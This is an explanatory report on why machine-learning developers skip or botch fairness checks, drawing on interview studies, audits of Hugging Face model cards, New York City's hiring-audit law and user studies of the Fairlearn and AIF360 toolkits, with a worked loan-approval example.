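Two months later, the researchers emailed 25 of the participants, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or adopting stricter labelling standards. None of the three who had read plain stories described a concrete change. The experiment is good evidence that a tailored example can get an uninterested developer to think harder about harms for ten minutes with a researcher present. But because the follow-up relies on self-reports from the minority who replied, the experiment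 is very weak evidence that the same developer will run a fairness check the following month.

### Confusing fairness with accuracy

A developer who accepts that fairness matters may still not know what it means. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* recruited 26 participants with messages that didn't mention fairness, which should have made the group less self-selected. One participant said it was the "first time I hear about fairness". Another, asked for an example from work, described a Covid-19 dataset and said that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair". By that rule, a model with 90% accuracy would pass even if it was wrong about everyone in one group.

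Eleven of the 26 used ordinary performance measures as a stand-in for fairness, and 12 described little or no fairness evaluation. Only three used measures designed for fairness, such as equalized odds. (Some people fell into more than one category.) Yet only four named unclear definitions or measures as a challenge, while 12 named problems with data. Lack of knowledge may still be a major obstacle, because people who think accuracy is fairness have no reason to report being confused about it.

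The most basic confusion may be quick to clear up. When the interviewers explained that fairness meant not discriminating against groups and gave an example, the participant with the 80% rule then gave much better-informed answers. Choosing a measure is harder. According to Deng and colleagues, interview studies from 2021 to 2025 found that even practitioners who wanted to use fairness toolkits often didn't understand the difference between equal opportunity and disparate impact. Disparate impact, like demographic parity, concerns overall approval rates.

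For the bank's loan model, the choice of fairness metric could decide whether the developer sees a problem. Suppose that group A also includes 200 applicants who would default, of whom the model approves 40, and group B includes 50, all of whom it approves. Adding these to the creditworthy applicants from before, the model approves 760 of 1,000 people in group A and 190 of 250 in group B, which is 76% of each. A developer who compares only these overall rates finds no gap, but equal opportunity still shows the 20-point gap among people who would repay.

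Developers often have to learn such distinctions by themselves. In *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners with some experience of responsible AI and 24 people who had developed training or learning resources on it. One interviewee said of their knowledge that "it was all self-learning". Participants searched internal repositories, online courses and social media, and many worried that what they found might be unreliable. One participant pointed out that newcomers might not know what to search for, because their company had variously used "fairness", "human-centered ML" and "responsible AI".

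Generative AI has widened the knowledge gap. A developer can count a loan model's approvals and denials for each group, but a chatbot can produce an almost unlimited range of text, and it is often unclear which groups a given answer affects. In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners struggled to say what a fair output would be.

### Work with no clear end

Fairness work can also put people off because they can't tell when they have done enough. *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML* (Mothilal, Guha and Ahmed, 2024) draws on 2023 interviews with 22 data scientists, engineers and other technical practitioners. All had practical experience of responsible machine learning, and 14 worked in the Global South. A team lead in public health said that the government was waiting for a model and "we can't perform fairness analysis forever".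 Five participants noted that most projects need continuous monitoring, since a fair model may become unfair as conditions change.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the repair. Sixteen of the 22 said ensuring fairness required good computing infrastructure, because they had to retrain and re-evaluate models with different settings. Nine said the usual approach was to try many methods and keep whichever gave the least biased results. The earlier calculation assumed that a developer knew a repair would take 40 hours. A developer who thinks it could take anywhere from a day to several months may well skip the fairness check, especially if the model already does well on the measures managers follow.

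A tool can make a fairness check feel more manageable by limiting it, for example to comparing two groups on one measure before each release. That might get a hesitant developer started. But the developer may then take the finished comparison as proof that the model is fair, even though it covers only the groups and the measure that someone chose in advance.

### Someone else's job

Some developers leave fairness to a colleague. In *Practitioner Insights*, one developer described the ethics documentation as something "the regulatory person" prepares. A researcher working on healthcare apps said that the "supervisor looks into fairness concerns, and assigns tasks to us". Either arrangement could work if the responsible person sees every model and knows how the developer built it, but it fails when each side assumes the other is checking.

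Diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less obliged to act when others could act instead, is a plausible explanation for missing fairness checks, but there is little direct evidence for it. These interviewees described how their teams divided the work, and nobody measured whether they checked less because of it. An older study by Harrington, which McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) cite in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, found that denial of responsibility had a larger effect than codes of conduct on whether information systems employees misused computers. That study covered acts such as writing viruses and committing bank fraud, which are very different from skipping a fairness check.

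### No power to act

Other developers see a problem but doubt that raising it would achieve anything. Seventeen of the 22 practitioners interviewed by Mothilal and colleagues said their bosses weren't available to hear about technical choices that could affect fairness. A senior data scientist tried to explain to non-technical colleagues that an assumption about the data might change the model's predictions in some cases. They replied that this was fine "as long as the model performed well" and the plots looked good.

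Ten participants said that pushing with little or no support eventually exhausted them. One had led a team working on city roads and infrastructure that tried for several months to involve people outside the team in the design. Without backing from elsewhere, the team lost motivation and relied on simplifying assumptions instead. Four others said they got so little feedback that they were sometimes unsure whether their choices affected the model's results.

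These people differ from the data scientists in Nahar and colleagues' company, who saw nothing to worry about. They would learn little from a vivid story about possible harms. A faster check might make their position worse by producing more findings for managers to ignore, unless the results also go to someone who can delay a release or pay for better data.

### Is awareness the main obstacle?

Campaigns, principles and introductory training are based on the assumption that developers would act differently if they knew more about the ethical issues. McNamara and colleagues tested a simple version of this assumption using the code of ethics of the ACM, a professional association for computing. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer and say what they would do in 11 dilemmas. About half the participants read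 that the company's culture was built on the ACM code and saw a short version of the code. The others read only that the culture was built on strong ethical standards.

The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's diesel cars behaved differently when they detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 were willing to write software to evade such a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

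The dilemmas were hypothetical, both groups had been told that ethics mattered, and samples of this size could miss a modest effect. McNamara and colleagues also list six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code of ethics was present, and two that found no effect. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) nevertheless cites several other studies to support the view that guidelines alone don't change professionals' decisions.

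One result from the 2018 experiment fits with the later work on stories. When the researchers asked afterwards whether participants had recognised any news stories, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software. The other students were significantly more willing to write it. Students who follow such news may already have been more scrupulous, so the scandal may not have changed anyone's mind. Only one professional mentioned it, too few to test for the same pattern among working developers.

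The 2018 experiment concerned software ethics in general, and awareness of responsible AI has risen since then. Deng and colleagues distinguish awareness (recognising that the issues exist and matter) from knowledge of how to address them and from the priority people give them over competing goals. In studies published between 2019 and 2022, many developers hadn't seen fairness or explainability as relevant to their work before taking part, and some believed their work raised no such issues. In more recent studies, even people without responsible AI roles could explain why responsible AI mattered. Knowledge and priority have lagged behind awareness, and recent studies still report problems with both.

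*Practitioner Insights* shows that people can be aware of fairness without acting on it. By the end of the interviews, most of the 26 participants could describe fairness reasonably well. But when the researchers asked how they balanced it against performance, usability and deadlines, 16 said it played no part in the decision, and one of them called it "the last priority".

A lack of general awareness is therefore no longer a convincing main explanation, at least in the mostly Western workplaces that researchers have studied. Awareness varies between countries. In a 2023 comparison that Deng and colleagues cite, Chinese practitioners were more optimistic about big data than American ones, who worried more about racial and gender inequality. In many places, developers who believe that AI should be fair may still not connect that belief with the data they are working on. Six of Nahar and colleagues'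 participants rated responsible AI as important but described little in their past work to match.

### Which developers a prompt could reach

A company's records don't show why a fairness check wasn't done. Suppose three data scientists at the bank each release a loan model without comparing its results across groups.

Ana never thought of the fairness check. She would have been willing to run it and had the afternoon free, but nothing in her routine reminded her. A prompt beside the accuracy score suits her well because it leads her to apply her general belief in fairness to a particular model when she can act on it. Even then, she may not know which measure to choose, or may decide that the check isn't worth the trouble.

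Ben thought of running the fairness check but gave up because he didn't know how equal opportunity differed from equal approval rates and couldn't tell how much work he would face if he found a gap. A reminder alone wouldn't add to what he already knows. A prompt that runs the comparison, suggests a measure and explains the choice could get him through the first steps. It couldn't supply missing data on applicants' race or decide how large a gap the bank should tolerate. For those he needs better data, training or a colleague who specialises in fairness.

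Carla considered the check and decided against it, and what would change her mind depends on her reason. If she believes her model can't treat anyone unfairly, an example from her own system might persuade her to look, as it did the code-generation specialist. If she expects no credit for the work, or thinks her manager will ignore the result, she may be judging her situation correctly. One of Mothilal and colleagues' participants, a data scientist at a consultancy, said "unless fairness comes as a requirement, we don't do it". Carla can dismiss an optional prompt, so the bank would have to reward the work, give her a way to report her findings to someone with authority, or make the check compulsory.

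Making the check compulsory would get Carla to record one, but it might achieve little else. Seven of Nahar and colleagues' participants followed responsible AI procedures mainly because their employers enforced them. Those who received plain stories listed obvious harms and routine remedies, and one asked, "Okay, is this the end of it?" The four who received sticky stories went further, and some started to connect the stories with gaps in their own work. So a prompt with the right content may improve a check that the employer already requires, even if it couldn't have persuaded the same person to do one voluntarily.

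None of these studies can show how many developers are like Ana, Ben or Carla. Nahar and colleagues deliberately recruited people with less interest in responsible AI, and they suspect that some participants hid their hostility to it. A company could get a rough idea from how its developers use its own tools. Developers who open a fairness check and abandon it halfway probably need help with it, while those who dismiss it within a second, model after model, have probably decided against doing it.

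## What published model cards and bias audits show

A developer can tell an interviewer that documentation matters and still publish a model with almost none. Anyone can check such claims by reading published model cards and bias audits and counting what they contain. Researchers have mostly studied cards on Hugging Face, a website where companies, academics and hobbyists share AI models.

### An audit of 132 documents

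In about 2022, before building their notebook tool, Bhat and colleagues assessed the public documentation of 132 models. Fifty of the documents came from popular models on Hugging Face and 28 from companies, including Nvidia and Salesforce. The other 54 came from GitHub, a site for sharing software code. Of these, 24 used the model card format, and the 30 that didn't mention it were a useful baseline.

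The researchers first tried to rate how well each document described its model, but the raters disagreed. They settled for 22 yes/no questions about whether the document included specific information at all, so a single vague sentence could count as a yes.

Even so, 18 of the 22 items appeared in fewer than half of the documents. The exceptions were the model's type, its date or version, its intended uses and the kind of data it could handle. Only 32% of the documents listed uses to avoid, and 35% discussed ethics or bias. Fewer than 10% explained how the developers had tried to reduce ethical problems, and fewer than 10% gave measurements to support the discussion.

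One company wrote on its card that it had tried to avoid bias "by not including demographic data in the model", and gave no further detail. That counts as discussing ethics, although proxy variables could have reintroduced the same bias. Nvidia was far more specific about a model that detects people, bags and faces. It warned that the model might struggle with objects that are smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20% hidden. Buyers can check these limits against their own cameras.

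The audit probably understates how much developers had disclosed in total, because the raters mostly left out linked papers, and 45 of the documents linked to an academic paper without summarising its main points. But readers of a model card aren't supposed to have to look for that information elsewhere.

### The Hugging Face label

Hugging Face displays every model's README, the text file that introduces a software project, under the label "Model Card". It also offers a guide and training materials on writing model cards. Yet the 50 Hugging Face documents contained, on average, about as much of the recommended information as the GitHub pages that never mentioned model cards. Only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias.

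Hugging Face didn't check what was in a README when a developer published a model, so even three lines of installation instructions were labeled a "model card." The label met Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge, since it forbade nothing and was easy to ignore. But it was a weak nudge because it appeared on the finished page, mainly for readers, and didn't prompt developers to answer questions or record test results while they still had them at hand.

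Companies, and GitHub developers who had chosen the model card format, more often included evaluation results and uses to avoid. The format may not be the reason, since some probably adopted it because they already cared about documentation, and some companies may have required it. Bhat and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the label had a small effect, because they had no record of the same Hugging Face pages before and after it appeared. But Hugging Face staff had written at least four of the Hugging Face cards on behalf of the models' creators.

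### What 32,000 cards contain

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) used software to search each model card for keywords that indicated particular sections, which let them examine far more cards than people could read. On 1 October 2022, Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models. Those with a card numbered 32,111 (43%) and accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
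|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

As Hugging Face grew, the share of model cards with a training section rose, while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections fell. Developers know how they trained a model, so they can write the training section from memory or copy in their settings. Describing a model's limitations takes more thought and perhaps more testing. Hugging Face's own user research had found that the limitations and uses sections were the hardest to write.

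Developers who reported an evaluation tended to give results only for the whole test set, which would hide a gap like the one in the bank's loan model.

Liang and colleagues found that the most-downloaded models had much fuller cards than average, whereas Bhat and colleagues had found no significant difference between more and less popular models. The two results are compatible because the comparison groups differed. Bhat and colleagues compared the top 100 models with the next 270, all of which had more than 5,000 downloads a month, while Liang and colleagues compared the top 100 with all models, including those hardly anybody used.

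Of the 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 had text that matched the template of AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that build a model and write part of its card. Only 97 other cards, 0.3% of the total, had such a section. This small natural experiment suggests that automation can fill in a section developers otherwise almost never write, though they may not have read the result. But software can estimate a model's carbon emissions without anyone deciding which groups matter or what counts as a harm, as a fairness check requires.

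### Does a fuller card pay its author?

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that better-informed users would reward publishers of good cards. Liang and colleagues tested part of this idea by adding detailed cards to 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote the new cards, which averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each. The researchers compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

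The study used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group that received cards. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a general rise in traffic to the site.

The first batch of 26 models showed no benefit, with downloads rising by 2.2% compared with 2.4% in the comparison group. In the second batch of 16 models, which received their model cards a week later, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. The average rise across all 42 models was about 12%, almost entirely because of the second batch.

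Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads. The small samples are a better explanation, since a few models that happened to become popular could have produced much of the difference between the batches.

If a larger study confirmed the 29% rise in downloads, 40 minutes of work would be well worth it for a developer who wants more users. But the result would still be weak evidence about fairness work. The new cards covered many subjects, so the extra downloads may have come from clearer instructions for running the model. Forty minutes is also enough time to write up known facts, but hardly enough to gather new test data and compare results by group. None of the cards tested disclosed a serious disparity, and such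 a disclosure might well drive users away.

More downloads also don't necessarily bring a model's owner income or a promotion. The owners had left their cards blank or nearly blank, and the experiment can't show whether they noticed the extra users or would have written the next card themselves.

*Learning From the Best* (2026) provides some evidence that the documentation features most associated with a model's popularity are those that help people understand what it is, try it, trace it to related work and cite it. In a sample of 18 popular cards, 12 also mentioned intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. But the main analysis measured the length of a card without distinguishing warnings from other text, so it doesn't show whether the warnings attracted users. Popular models may also have better cards because their developers have more staff, or more users asking questions.

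### Audits from 2025 and 2026

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found some form of card for 498 of them, though the quality varied widely. Several developers had a recognisable style across their cards, which suggests that company templates strongly influence what individual authors write.

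Risk information in model cards has grown much more slowly than the number of cards with a section for it. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares two snapshots of Hugging Face. In the one that runs through 2022, 4,546 cards had a section related to risk, and 4,179 of these contained some information about it. In the snapshot up to 2024, 64,116 cards had such a section, but only 9,668 contained substantive information. The number of cards with a risk section grew fourteenfold, while the number with real information about risk slightly more than doubled.

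A plausible explanation is that templates or publishing tools now insert the heading and many developers leave the section blank. The figures alone can't confirm this. If so, inserting the heading made the section very common but didn't get most developers to think about risk.

Other recent audits also found plenty of technical detail. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. About 60% covered out-of-scope uses, nearly twice the share in Bhat and colleagues' audit, but the samples and scoring methods differ too much to establish an improvement. Only about 20% covered interpretability, the extent to which people can understand how a model reaches its outputs.

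*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers about 97,900 models. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of what went into a model. The paper's software found technical limitations for 17% of the models, a safety risk assessment for 10%, and a stated intended use for none. The last figure can't be right, because people who have read model cards have found intended uses stated on them. The low figures must partly reflect information that developers wrote in a form the software couldn't recognise.

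Dataset documentation seems at least as thin. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites Kapitsaki's study of 11,682 cards for popular datasets. Only 6.8% of the cards had a section on bias and limitations, and 3.5% described where the data came from. A developer who downloads a dataset without this information may have no way to know which groups it leaves out.

These results are compatible with the interviews in which practitioners described better procedures since 2023. Hugging Face is open to students and hobbyists, who have no employer to reward or punish them, and companies keep much of their documentation private. But anyone choosing a public model in late 2026 still can't rely on its card for information about harms to particular groups.

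### A law that requires bias audits

Model cards on Hugging Face are largely voluntary, but New York City requires bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to do so. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, and must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

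The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing the women's rate of 40% by the men's rate of 50% gives an impact ratio of 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

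The impact ratio compares overall selection rates, so it can miss a gap in equal opportunity. A hiring tool with the same figures as the extended loan example would have a perfect ratio of 1.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked how many employers had posted bias audit reports or notices to candidates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then verified the results and emailed employers to catch omissions. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both.

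The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent all New York employers. The students also couldn't see notices that candidates receive only after applying. But a later search by Gerchick and colleagues also found few audits. By November 2024, they had found them for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest American firms by revenue. An industry report they cite estimates that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, although the law may not cover much of that software.

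### Employers decide whether the law applies

Many employers without a posted audit may have been obeying the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this test, and the law provides no formal way to challenge their decision.

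Two firms that buy the same software for ranking candidates can face different audit requirements. A firm that gives the software's score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and interviews and work samples 30% each, has to commission an audit. A firm that gives the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each, and doesn't use the score to overrule them, doesn't need one, even though the software could reject the same people. Job seekers have no way to see the weights.

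Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One of the others used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs based in New York City. In *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, the employment law firm Fisher Phillips tells employers they can properly consider themselves exempt as long as human managers play the predominant role in decisions.

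Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use a hiring tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided it is exempt. It might also have commissioned an audit and withheld the results. The researchers could therefore count the employers that complied but not those that broke the law.

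Withholding a bad result can make financial sense. A single violation that continued all year would cost an employer at most $547,500 in penalties. If the employer put its chance of having to pay at 1%, the expected cost would be $5,475. Publishing a ratio below 0.8 could help job applicants or federal officials bring a much more expensive discrimination case, and Local Law 144 doesn't protect employers that disclose their results from such a case.

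In a related study by Groves and colleagues, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to post it. The posted results are consistent with selective posting. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although people in the auditing industry said that many tools, perhaps most, would score below that.

### What the posted audits contain

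Gerchick and colleagues later gathered 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. The contrast with earlier findings is smaller than it looks, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted if any one of them is below 0.8. Still, the result shows that some employers will publish unfavourable figures.

Many of the figures are also less certain than they look. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group. If the tool evaluated A known members of the group and selected S of them, and x applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies between

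S / (A + x) and (S + x) / (A + x).

If a group has 100 known applicants, 50 of whom were selected, and another 50 applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate could be from 33% to 67%. If the most-selected group has a rate of 50%, the reported impact ratio is 1, but the true ratio could be as low as 0.67. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the audits could have been below 0.8. When the researchers assumed that the unidentified applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

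Some audits may have had no connection to real hiring decisions. The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too little historical data, and 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one case, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Auditors can also pool data from several employers, so a company may post an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. One vendor nevertheless announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were not influenced by "any biases".

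### Enforcement and the position in Europe

New York City's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. A rejected candidate who doesn't know that an employer used a covered tool is unlikely to complain. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

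The state's auditors called the city's 311 information line with test questions about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. City officials had not followed their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may become stricter.

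Local Law 144 is therefore a poor test of how developers and employers would respond to a firm legal duty, because an employer could often decide that it was exempt and had little reason to expect a challenge. By contrast, the engineers who followed their lawyers' instructions in Yan and colleagues' study received those instructions early and couldn't waive them. Local Law 144 did lead some companies to commission audits they might otherwise have skipped, and Wright and colleagues think its main benefit may be to make employers measure and discuss what their tools do.

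As of December 2026, the European Union AI Act's documentation and bias duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. According to the law firm VdA, a July 2026 amendment postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, and until 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), allows companies to process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

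### What public records leave out

Most models that decide on loans or job applications never appear on Hugging Face, and their documentation stays inside the company. A bank could test every lending model by group and publish nothing. Legal risk gives companies another reason to keep results private. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers conduct a "privileged" review of their audits, which generally means that opponents in court can't demand to see it.

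A complete document can still be inaccurate. Bhat and colleagues checked only whether information was present, and Liang and colleagues' software searched for keywords. Someone would have to obtain the model and retest it to check a stated error rate. Gerchick and colleagues found audits whose reported selection rates didn't match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table. Readers can catch that kind of mistake themselves, but they can't detect a poor choice of test data if the author doesn't disclose it.

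Records also rarely show why a developer left something out. An empty fairness section could mean that its author, like Ana, Ben and Carla, never compared the groups, or that the author compared them, found a gap and deleted the result.

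## What happens when practitioners use separate fairness toolkits

To learn why practitioners skip fairness checks or make mistakes in them, researchers can give them a fairness toolkit and watch or question them as they use it. The two most detailed studies of this kind, published in 2022 and 2023, both used Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, and AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), which IBM developed.

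### Eleven practitioners and a tutoring model

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, recruited people who had encountered fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. The eleven who completed the study had an average of five years' experience in programming and three in machine learning.

Each participant first spent 30 to 60 minutes alone with a notebook containing data on about 650 students at Portuguese secondary schools. The task was to build a model to help teachers decide who needed extra tutoring. In an hour-long interview, participants then explored both toolkits, picked one, and tried to write code to measure and reduce unfairness in their model. They thought aloud as they worked, so the researchers could spot mistakes the participants hadn't noticed.

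Most participants made mistakes before they opened a toolkit. Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features. None of those seven considered whether other features might be proxies for these. Five of the seven participants who had set out to predict a number, such as a grade, switched to predicting a category after seeing that the toolkits supported this better. Only two participants objected to changing the problem to suit the software.

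When writing code, most participants copied examples from the tutorials, and only one tried to work out what a particular measure or sensitive feature would imply. Yet many had said earlier that they would want advice from experts in education or law. The time limit may have encouraged copying, but participants said they would do the same at work. In an accompanying online survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered the question said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem.

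Ten of the 11 participants said they could adopt a toolkit at work only if it fitted easily into their existing workflow. Participants also wanted a quick start, clearer explanations of the measures, and charts they could show to colleagues who don't program. Some saw the toolkits mainly as a way to learn. In the survey, 32 of 39 respondents chose learning about fairness concepts as a likely reason to explore a toolkit.

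### Before and after a tutorial

In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) compared 30 people with different amounts of experience. Eleven had used Fairlearn, nine had used AIF360, and ten had no practical experience of fairness methods. All of them talked through how they would build a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The ten newcomers then had a tutorial on one toolkit and did a similar task, predicting how heavily people would use medical services.

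During the first task, the newcomers did not readily think about fairness. After the tutorial, they began to discuss whether the model's outputs might be unfair and how to balance different fairness measures against each other and against accuracy. The study had no comparison group that did both tasks without a tutorial, so some of the change may have come from practice or from the interviewer's questions. One newcomer credited the discussion more than the toolkit.

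Despite the tutorial, 12 of the 30 participants ran every measure in the toolkit without considering what it meant, and accepted the model once certain values looked good enough. They included six of the 10 newcomers, four of the nine people with moderate experience, and two of the 11 with the most. The groups are small, and the experienced people may have differed in other ways, but 12 is a lot for volunteers who mostly took part to learn about the subject or help research.

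### Who uses toolkits now

Both studies describe people encountering toolkits when few practitioners used them. According to Deng and colleagues' 2026 review, studies before 2022 consistently found little familiarity with toolkits, while research since 2023 has found practitioners using them to audit products and adapting them to their own needs. However, *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) found that software companies rarely used the available tools in everyday testing. The two recent findings may describe different people, since fairness specialists can use a toolkit regularly while most developers at the same company never open it.

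Practical use of fairness toolkits is still rare in public code. For *Fairness Set and Forgotten*, Cannavale, Voria and colleagues searched GitHub in March 2025 for projects that imported any of seven fairness toolkits. They found 1,096, but nearly half were teaching materials, academic experiments or code for reproducing research papers. Only 20 were distinct projects that applied machine learning to a practical problem. Even that count is probably too high, because several may be student coursework. Ten have no recorded activity outside a three-month period in autumn 2024, and two have what looks like a course code in their names.

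Of the 106 calls to toolkit functions in the 20 projects, 99 measured or displayed bias and only seven were meant to reduce it. Developers may have fixed some problems without the toolkit, for example by collecting more data. Cannavale and colleagues report that measurement code stayed in place for a median of about 620 days, compared with 140 for code meant to reduce bias. The 620-day figure can't describe a typical project, because only one of the 20 had a recorded history that long. The search missed most company code because it is private.

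Wider use of the toolkits hasn't ended the confusion described earlier over fairness measures. Deng and colleagues' review reports that in 2025, people Cinca and colleagues interviewed also didn't understand the differences between ways of reducing bias, such as changing how a model learns and adjusting its predictions afterwards.

### Finding a toolkit

A developer at the bank who wants to check a loan model has to know that fairness toolkits exist and choose one. In the earlier studies, many participants had never heard of them. Developers who have heard of them must judge whether a toolkit suits their problem and whether anyone still maintains it. Participants in the study by Balayn and colleagues said they considered maintenance, but they often knew only one of the two toolkits, Fairlearn and AIF360. Some chose Fairlearn and others chose AIF360, in both cases because the toolkit worked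 with their existing code.

A toolkit can also lose a feature that people depend on. Six of the 11 participants in the tutoring study praised a Fairlearn dashboard that displayed results as charts, but Fairlearn's developers had stopped work on it by the time the study came out. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) found no earlier research on how open-source fairness tools vary in use and maintenance, so newcomers have had little independent help choosing a toolkit.

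*Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) describes interviews by Lee and colleagues in which practitioners found six well-known toolkits hard to learn and poorly integrated into their work.

### Getting demographic data, and throwing it away

A toolkit can't compare groups unless the data record who belongs to which. Teams often lack this information, as the workshops in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* found, and what is available varies by country. A data scientist in Sweden told Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues that datasets there don't commonly include race. Researchers are working on ways around the problem, such as estimating fairness, or at least bounding it, from incomplete data (*Beyond Internal Data*, 2025). But such methods probably require more statistical knowledge than an ordinary comparison does.

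Developers who have the data may delete it, hoping to make the model fair. Suppose the bank's first model used race and produced the 20-point gap. The developer removes race and retrains the model. The new model relies heavily on postal code, and approves 95% of creditworthy applicants in the north of the city and 45% in the south, regardless of their group.

| Creditworthy applicants approved | North | South | Whole city |
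|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 684 of 720 | 36 of 80 | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| Group B | 95 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 140 of 200 (70%) |

The model now treats the two groups identically within each area, but the gap is still 20 points because half of group B's applicants live in the south, compared with only a tenth of group A's.

Removing race from the model's inputs may still be right, and the law may require it, but it does not ensure that the model is fair. A safer approach, where the law allows, is to keep data on race in a separate file and use it only to test the model.

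### Choosing a measure

AIF360 offers more than 70 measures of bias, many of which overlap. Majumder and colleagues, cited by Cannavale and colleagues, sorted 26 measures for classification models into seven groups, each measuring something different. A developer who runs all 26 therefore gets roughly seven different answers and still has to work out which one matters for the decision at hand.

The extended loan example, which included applicants who would default, shows how easily one of those answers can mislead.

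| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 76% | 76% | 0 |
| Creditworthy applicants approved | 90% | 70% | 20 |
| Future defaulters approved | 20% | 100% | 80 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 95% | 74% | 21 |
| Correct decisions | 88% | 56% | 32 |

A developer could run all five comparisons and report only the first, under the heading "no difference in approval rates between groups". The heading would be true, but readers would not learn that the model is much worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones in group B.

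This can happen without dishonesty, because someone who doesn't know what the measures mean may see one reassuring zero among several worse numbers and assume the model has passed the most important test. Running many measures is fine, and often sensible, as long as the team decides beforehand which ones matter most and reports the others too.

### Fitting the toolkit to existing code

Small technical similarities to familiar tools matter a lot to people with little time. Eight of the 11 participants in the tutoring study remarked that Fairlearn's commands resembled those of scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library they already used. One said their first consideration was how easily they could add a toolkit to their current project.

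When a toolkit doesn't suit a project, developers may change the project to fit it. The participants who switched to categories made their fairness check easier but may have made their model less useful. Teachers with limited tutoring hours might want to know how far behind each student is, and a model that only sorts students into "needs help" and "doesn't need help" can't distinguish someone who narrowly misses the threshold from someone who has learned almost nothing. Other developers may give up on the toolkit. One survey respondent had found it hard to apply AIF360 to many of the company's models because they didn't make yes-or-no predictions, and one of the 11 interviewees needed methods for recommender systems that neither toolkit included.

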